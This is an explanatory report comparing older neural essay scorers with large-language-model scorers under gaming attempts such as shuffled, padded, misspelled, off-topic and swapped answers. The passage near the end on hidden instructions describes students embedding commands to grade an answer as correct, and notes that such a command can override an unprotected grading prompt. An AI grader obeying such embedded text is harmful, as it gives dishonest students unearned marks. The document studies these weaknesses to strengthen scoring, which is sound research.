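Each national group had only 15 to 30 test takers, so the differences between the groups are imprecise. But even under the better instructions, proctors upheld 29% of the false alerts. If the network wrongly flags 1% of honest test takers, about 29 in every 10,000 would have a false alert upheld against them. The rate could be higher, because a session that triggers a real false alarm may look more suspicious than the ones in the experiment. Human review therefore protects honest writers less well when reviewers have to judge how someone wrote an essay than when they judge only the essay itself.

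The number of questions also affects security. Duolingo says that its test draws on tens of thousands of items, which makes it harder to share content in advance. Hao's search for overlapping passages, however, needs a small set of questions that the company knows beforehand. At 200 machine-written essays per question, it would take 10,000 essays to cover 50 questions and four million to cover 20,000. A testing company therefore has to choose between making prepared answers harder to use and making them easier to recognize. Even a large pool gives little protection against a template that fits any question.

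## Do scorers built on large language models still need these defenses?

A large language model can score an essay without training on any scored essays. It uses a rubric, which describes what an essay needs for each score, and what it learned about writing in its general training. A neural scorer has only human scores to learn from, whereas a rubric can list organization and relevance as criteria. The model may still take off too few marks when an essay is disorganized or off topic.

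### Scoring from a rubric

In the simplest setup, the model receives the essay question, the rubric, the range of possible scores and the essay, and returns a score with a short explanation. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, tested six GPT and Llama models this way, including GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout, on essays from two ASAP prompts and 1,917 essays by university students learning English. Agreement with the human scores was fairly weak. The models tended to score short or underdeveloped essays higher than people did, and longer essays with small language errors lower.

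The models that Mathew and colleagues tested reward length less than human raters do. This weakens one old reason to pad a short essay, but it also means the models give thin essays too much credit.

Weak agreement can also mean that a model marks too strictly or too generously, even if it ranks the essays well. Suppose human scores have a standard deviation of one point, and a model gives every essay exactly one point less than the humans did. It ranks the essays perfectly, but its QWK is only 2/(2 + 1), or 0.67. Developers can correct this by adding a few scored essays to the instructions or by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on scored essays. They can also have the model judge particular features of an essay, then turn those judgments into a mark using a regression fitted to human scores.

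Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, found that careful instructions also brought language models close to a traditional scorer. Their study measured accuracy and fairness on ordinary essays, not resistance to gaming.

### Shuffled essays

*Beyond Agreement* (Wang, Hu and Zhao, 2024) is the best comparison of old and new scorers on the same altered essays. It compared BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, trained on 9,900 TOEFL essays, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 3 models, which were given no scored examples. All seven scored 1,100 other essays in their original form and after several changes. In one version, a program shuffled every sentence in the essay. In another, it misspelled 30% of the words in half the sentences. In a third, GPT-4 corrected the errors and rewrote the essay with more advanced vocabulary and more complex sentences.

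The table gives each scorer's QWK on the original essays and the average change in score on a scale of 1 to 5:

| Scorer | QWK | Sentences shuffled | Words misspelled | More elaborate language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.736 | −0.01 | −0.92 | +0.42 |
| RoBERTa | 0.739 | −0.02 | −0.79 | +0.24 |
| DeBERTa | 0.741 | −0.06 | −0.92 | +0.33 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.408 | −0.42 | −0.76 | +0.27 |
| GPT-4 | 0.380 | −0.29 | −0.80 | +0.66 |
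| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.297 | −0.23 | −0.37 | +0.57 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.390 | −0.19 | −0.56 | +1.19 |

The language models lowered their scores for shuffled essays, while the BERT-type scorers hardly did. Part of the difference could come from how Wang and colleagues calculated the scores. The BERT-type scorers only choose between low, medium and high, so the researchers converted the probabilities of the three levels into a number from 1 to 5. When a classifier is very confident, a small change can fail to show in that number. But the same scorers took off almost a full point for misspellings, so they were not generally insensitive to changes.

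They also took off more than a point when a program swapped words within sentences. Singla and colleagues, by contrast, found that a BERT scorer barely reacted to scrambled words. The training essays may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues used essays by learners of English, among whom broken grammar probably goes with low marks, so a scorer could learn to penalize it. That would not help it detect shuffled sentences, because shuffling whole sentences leaves the grammar intact.

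The language models still lower scores only slightly for scrambled essays. An essay that GPT-4 would give 4.0 gets about 3.7 with every sentence out of place, while misspelling some of its words lowers the score more than twice as much. Few teachers would deduct so little for sentences in random order, and a testing program that wanted scrambled essays to fail could not rely on these scores. However, all of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and no one appears to have repeated the test on current ones.

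The written explanations were no better at revealing the problem. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 comment on 200 pairs of original and altered essays, then asked three trained annotators to detect the alteration from the comments alone. The annotators detected it in 80% of the essays with swapped words but only 20% of the fully shuffled ones, or about five of 25 pairs. The researchers attribute this to the original essays, which were written by school students learning English and were not well organized, so GPT-4 suggested better organization for both versions. A teacher who read only the comments would seldom notice that a student's sentences were in random order.

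Elaborate language had the opposite effect, and some of the language models are more vulnerable to it than the older scorers. One rewrite changed a student's plan to "open my own personal store" into an ambition to "inaugurate my own boutique", and turned the store into an "emporium". Llama 3 (70B) scored such rewrites more than a point higher on average. A test of English should give some credit for a wide vocabulary, so not all of this increase is a mistake. But the rewriting is close to the habit that worried Perelman, memorizing impressive words, and the result suggests that this habit could still raise scores.

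### Copied, padded and off-topic answers

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a newer system with a different purpose. Both work for Acuity Insights, whose situational judgment test asks students how they would handle difficulties at work or in their studies. In one scenario, two friends leading a group project disagree about whether to impose a strict schedule, and the student has to explain how they could have planned the project better with the group. The test measures skills such as collaboration, and spelling and style are not supposed to count.

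In the scoring system, models from the GPT-5 family judge how far a response shows the behavior that the question is about, and a regression turns these judgments into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan's team built the system with 26,571 responses that trained human raters had scored, and it performed about as well as the raters did.

A simplified version with invented weights might use

score = 1 + 2*a* + 2*b*

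where *a* is how well the response deals with the disagreement and *b* is how well it involves the group, each from 0 to 1. A response with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.5 scores 3.6. Length does not appear in the formula, so pasting in a second copy should gain nothing unless the language model changes its judgment of *a* or *b*.

Walsh and Ivan chose 545 responses covering all 30 questions and the whole range of scores. They altered each one in several ways and scored it again. The table includes Cohen's *d*, which gives the size of the change relative to the spread of the scores. Researchers commonly treat 0.2 as small and 0.8 as large.

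| Change to the response | Average score | Change in score | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – | – |
| Whole response repeated | 2.82 | −0.29 | −0.24 |
| Added sentence naming the skill tested | 3.09 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Added retelling of the scenario | 3.12 | +0.01 | 0.01 |
| Added all-purpose sentence | 3.28 | +0.17 | 0.16 |
| 30% of characters altered | 2.98 | −0.13 | −0.11 |
| 40% of characters altered | 2.24 | −0.87 | −0.70 |
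| 50% of characters altered | 1.70 | −1.41 | −1.28 |
| Simpler language (grade 3 level) | 2.89 | −0.22 | −0.19 |
| More complex language (grade 13 level) | 3.22 | +0.11 | 0.10 |
| Swapped with an answer about the same skill | 2.38 | −0.73 | −0.62 |
| Swapped with an answer about another skill | 1.69 | −1.42 | −1.33 |

The original responses had an average reading level between grades 10 and 11. Milder changes to the spelling or the reading level moved the average score by no more than 0.11. The score first dropped noticeably, by 0.31, when the program altered 35% of the characters. At 30%, "results" had already become "esflts" and "indicate" had become "indicape", so the language models could interpret text that most people would find hard to read.

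Repeating the response lowered the score, which Walsh and Ivan present as contradicting the large rise that Ravindran and Choi found with DeBERTa. The two studies used the same manipulation but differed in almost every other way. The responses in Walsh and Ivan's study averaged 54 words, fewer than three sentences, and length is a much weaker sign of quality in a short answer about teamwork than in an essay. The experiment shows that a scorer can be built so that repeating text doesn't raise the score, but not that replacing DeBERTa with GPT-5 in an essay test would have the same effect.

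The all-purpose sentence, a promise to approach the situation in a respectful and non-judgmental way, was the only addition that clearly helped. The average gain was small but probably larger for weak answers, since the standard deviation of the scores fell from 1.17 to 1.02, as it would if low scores rose more than high ones. Walsh and Ivan tested only one such sentence and call for research on combinations of them, which a coached student would use.

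The swapped answers are the closest thing in the study to a memorized response. Answers about a different skill lost 1.42 points, and 35.0% of them received the lowest possible score. Answers about the same skill lost only half as much, because they still showed some of the behavior being scored, and 13.2% received the lowest score. A student who memorized one good answer about collaboration could therefore expect some credit for it on any question about collaboration, though less than for an answer that addressed the question.

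Walsh and Ivan conclude that scorers built on language models may overcome existing systems' tendency to overweight length. They did not test fluent nonsense like the BABEL generator's, or shuffled sentences, which would mean little in such short responses. They also chose every alteration in advance, so the results do not cover an adaptive attacker.

### Credit for reasoning that the student did not write

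A language model can credit students with explanations they never gave, a mistake that is impossible for a scorer that outputs only a number. Qwen 2.5, an open model with 72 billion parameters, sometimes did this in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), which studied short answers to science questions, not essays. The researchers gave the model each question with a reference answer and grading guidelines, but did not train it for the task.

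They then replaced the students' answers with fixed texts that deserved no credit. Some were a single word or "I don't know", some contained praise for the answer, and others contained instructions to grade it as correct or imitated the format of a grading result. The model rejected more than 90% of these texts in every category. It did worst on the word "solution", which it graded correct in 4.6% of cases and partially correct in another 5%. In one of these cases it generated an explanation that the student had correctly described why two cups of liquid would have the same mass. Since the answer was only one word, that explanation must have come from the question and the reference answer.

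GPT-4 apparently did something similar in the medical test that Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues studied. At a success rate of 9.6%, a student who knows nothing would get some credit on roughly one question in ten. Essays seldom have a reference answer, so a model has less to draw on, but it could still fill in a missing link between two points and give the student credit for it. No one appears to have measured how often this happens.

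Invented content can also lower a student's mark. In one test, a program replaced words in a correct answer about the hardness of minerals with poor synonyms, which made the answer nearly ungrammatical and might have justified a lower mark. However, the model marked it wrong with the explanation that the student had named quartz, a word that was not in the answer.

Asking the model several times is one way to find unreliable grades. Deng and colleagues ran each answer ten times and sent it to a person if too few of the grades agreed. They measured the effect on ordinary answers for a simple choice between correct and incorrect, and for a scheme with five categories:

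| Grading scheme | Agreement required | Answers graded by the model | Accuracy on those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two categories | Low | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Two categories | High | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five categories | Low | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five categories | High | 54.0% | 64.1% |

With five categories, people would have to grade almost half the answers for a gain of less than five percentage points. The researchers did not report whether the method catches the one-word answers. It would miss them if the model made the same mistake in most of the ten runs.

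Instructions hidden in a response are a new weakness that none of the defenses for older scorers was built to handle. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that a strongly worded command at the end of an essay can override a simple, unprotected grading prompt.

### Changing the rubric or training the model further

A language model that is too lenient with shuffled essays can be told to penalize incoherence heavily, but honest essays may then lose marks too. *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs* (2025) tested rubrics that differed in tone but had nearly the same meaning. With a neutral rubric, the models gave exactly the human score to about 74% of the essays. Negative wording lowered the average by 1.2 points on a scale of 0 to 6 compared with human scores, and positive wording raised it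 by 0.2. The size of the effect depended on the model, with Gemini 2.5 Flash marking down middling essays far more often than GPT-4o. A testing program that adds a warning about incoherence would therefore have to rescore a large sample of honest essays first, and do so again whenever it changed the model.

Scoring each criterion separately could be safer. Suppose a shuffled essay gets 4 for content, 4 for language and 1 for organization. Its average is 3, only one point below an essay that gets 4 on everything. But the program can also flag the three-point gap between organization and the other criteria and send the essay to a person. This gap is much like the one between the essay score and the coherence score in Farag and colleagues' joint network, but using it doesn't require thousands of shuffled training essays. It would work only if the model gave shuffled essays a very low mark for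 organization, and the small changes that Wang and colleagues found in the overall scores make this doubtful for the models of 2024. No published experiment appears to have compared a single overall score with separate criteria on the same shuffled essays.

The results from Acuity suggest that criteria for relevance should refer to the particular question. Swapped answers did much better when they came from a question about the same skill, so general criteria for collaboration evidently let through a lot of text about other situations. A criterion such as "explains how the two leaders could have planned with the group" would be harder to satisfy with a memorized answer. However, someone has to write one for every question, which a general rubric avoids.

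In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, adding scored essays to the instructions raised GPT-4's QWK on the TOEFL essays from 0.380 to 0.477 but lowered GPT-3.5's from 0.408 to 0.314. Fine-tuning was more effective. GPT-3.5 reached 0.592 after training on 100 essays and came close to the BERT-type scorers after about 400.

GPT-3.5 mostly stayed sensitive to sentence order after this training, even though the scored essays were all ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues tested five versions, fine-tuned on 50 to 800 essays, on a second collection by English learners in grades 8 to 12. When a program shuffled the sentences within each paragraph, four of the versions lowered their scores by 0.09 to 0.18 points. The version trained on 200 essays scored the shuffled texts 0.06 points higher, which is about the margin of error. The BERT-type scorers lowered their scores by no more than 0.02. The researchers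 describe GPT-3.5's sensitivity as stable, which is a little too strong given the exception.

Nobody seems to have published work on fine-tuning a language-model scorer on shuffled or padded essays with suitable marks. This might take fewer examples than adversarial training of an older scorer, since the language model already reacts to disorder and would only have to learn to react more strongly. Developers would still have to decide what marks the damaged essays should get, and the scorer could still fail on kinds of damage that weren't in its training data.

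### Testing programs that use such scorers

The testing company Acuity Insights has built a scorer on large language models and described it publicly. Its test is mainly for low-stakes feedback during a course of study, so a student gains little by fooling it. It is unclear whether any major high-stakes essay test has switched to such a scorer. A company that advertises AI scoring may mean an engine like e-rater rather than a large language model.

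Walsh and Ivan see value in a separate flag for unusual responses, even for their own system. Most off-topic answers scored above the minimum, and a flag would let the company give them a fixed score or warn whoever uses the results. Older checks for unusual responses, such as a list of known templates or software that finds repeated paragraphs, take little compute and work the same way whether the scorer is GPT-5 or an LSTM. A template that fits the question well would satisfy most rubrics, so the list may be needed as much as before.
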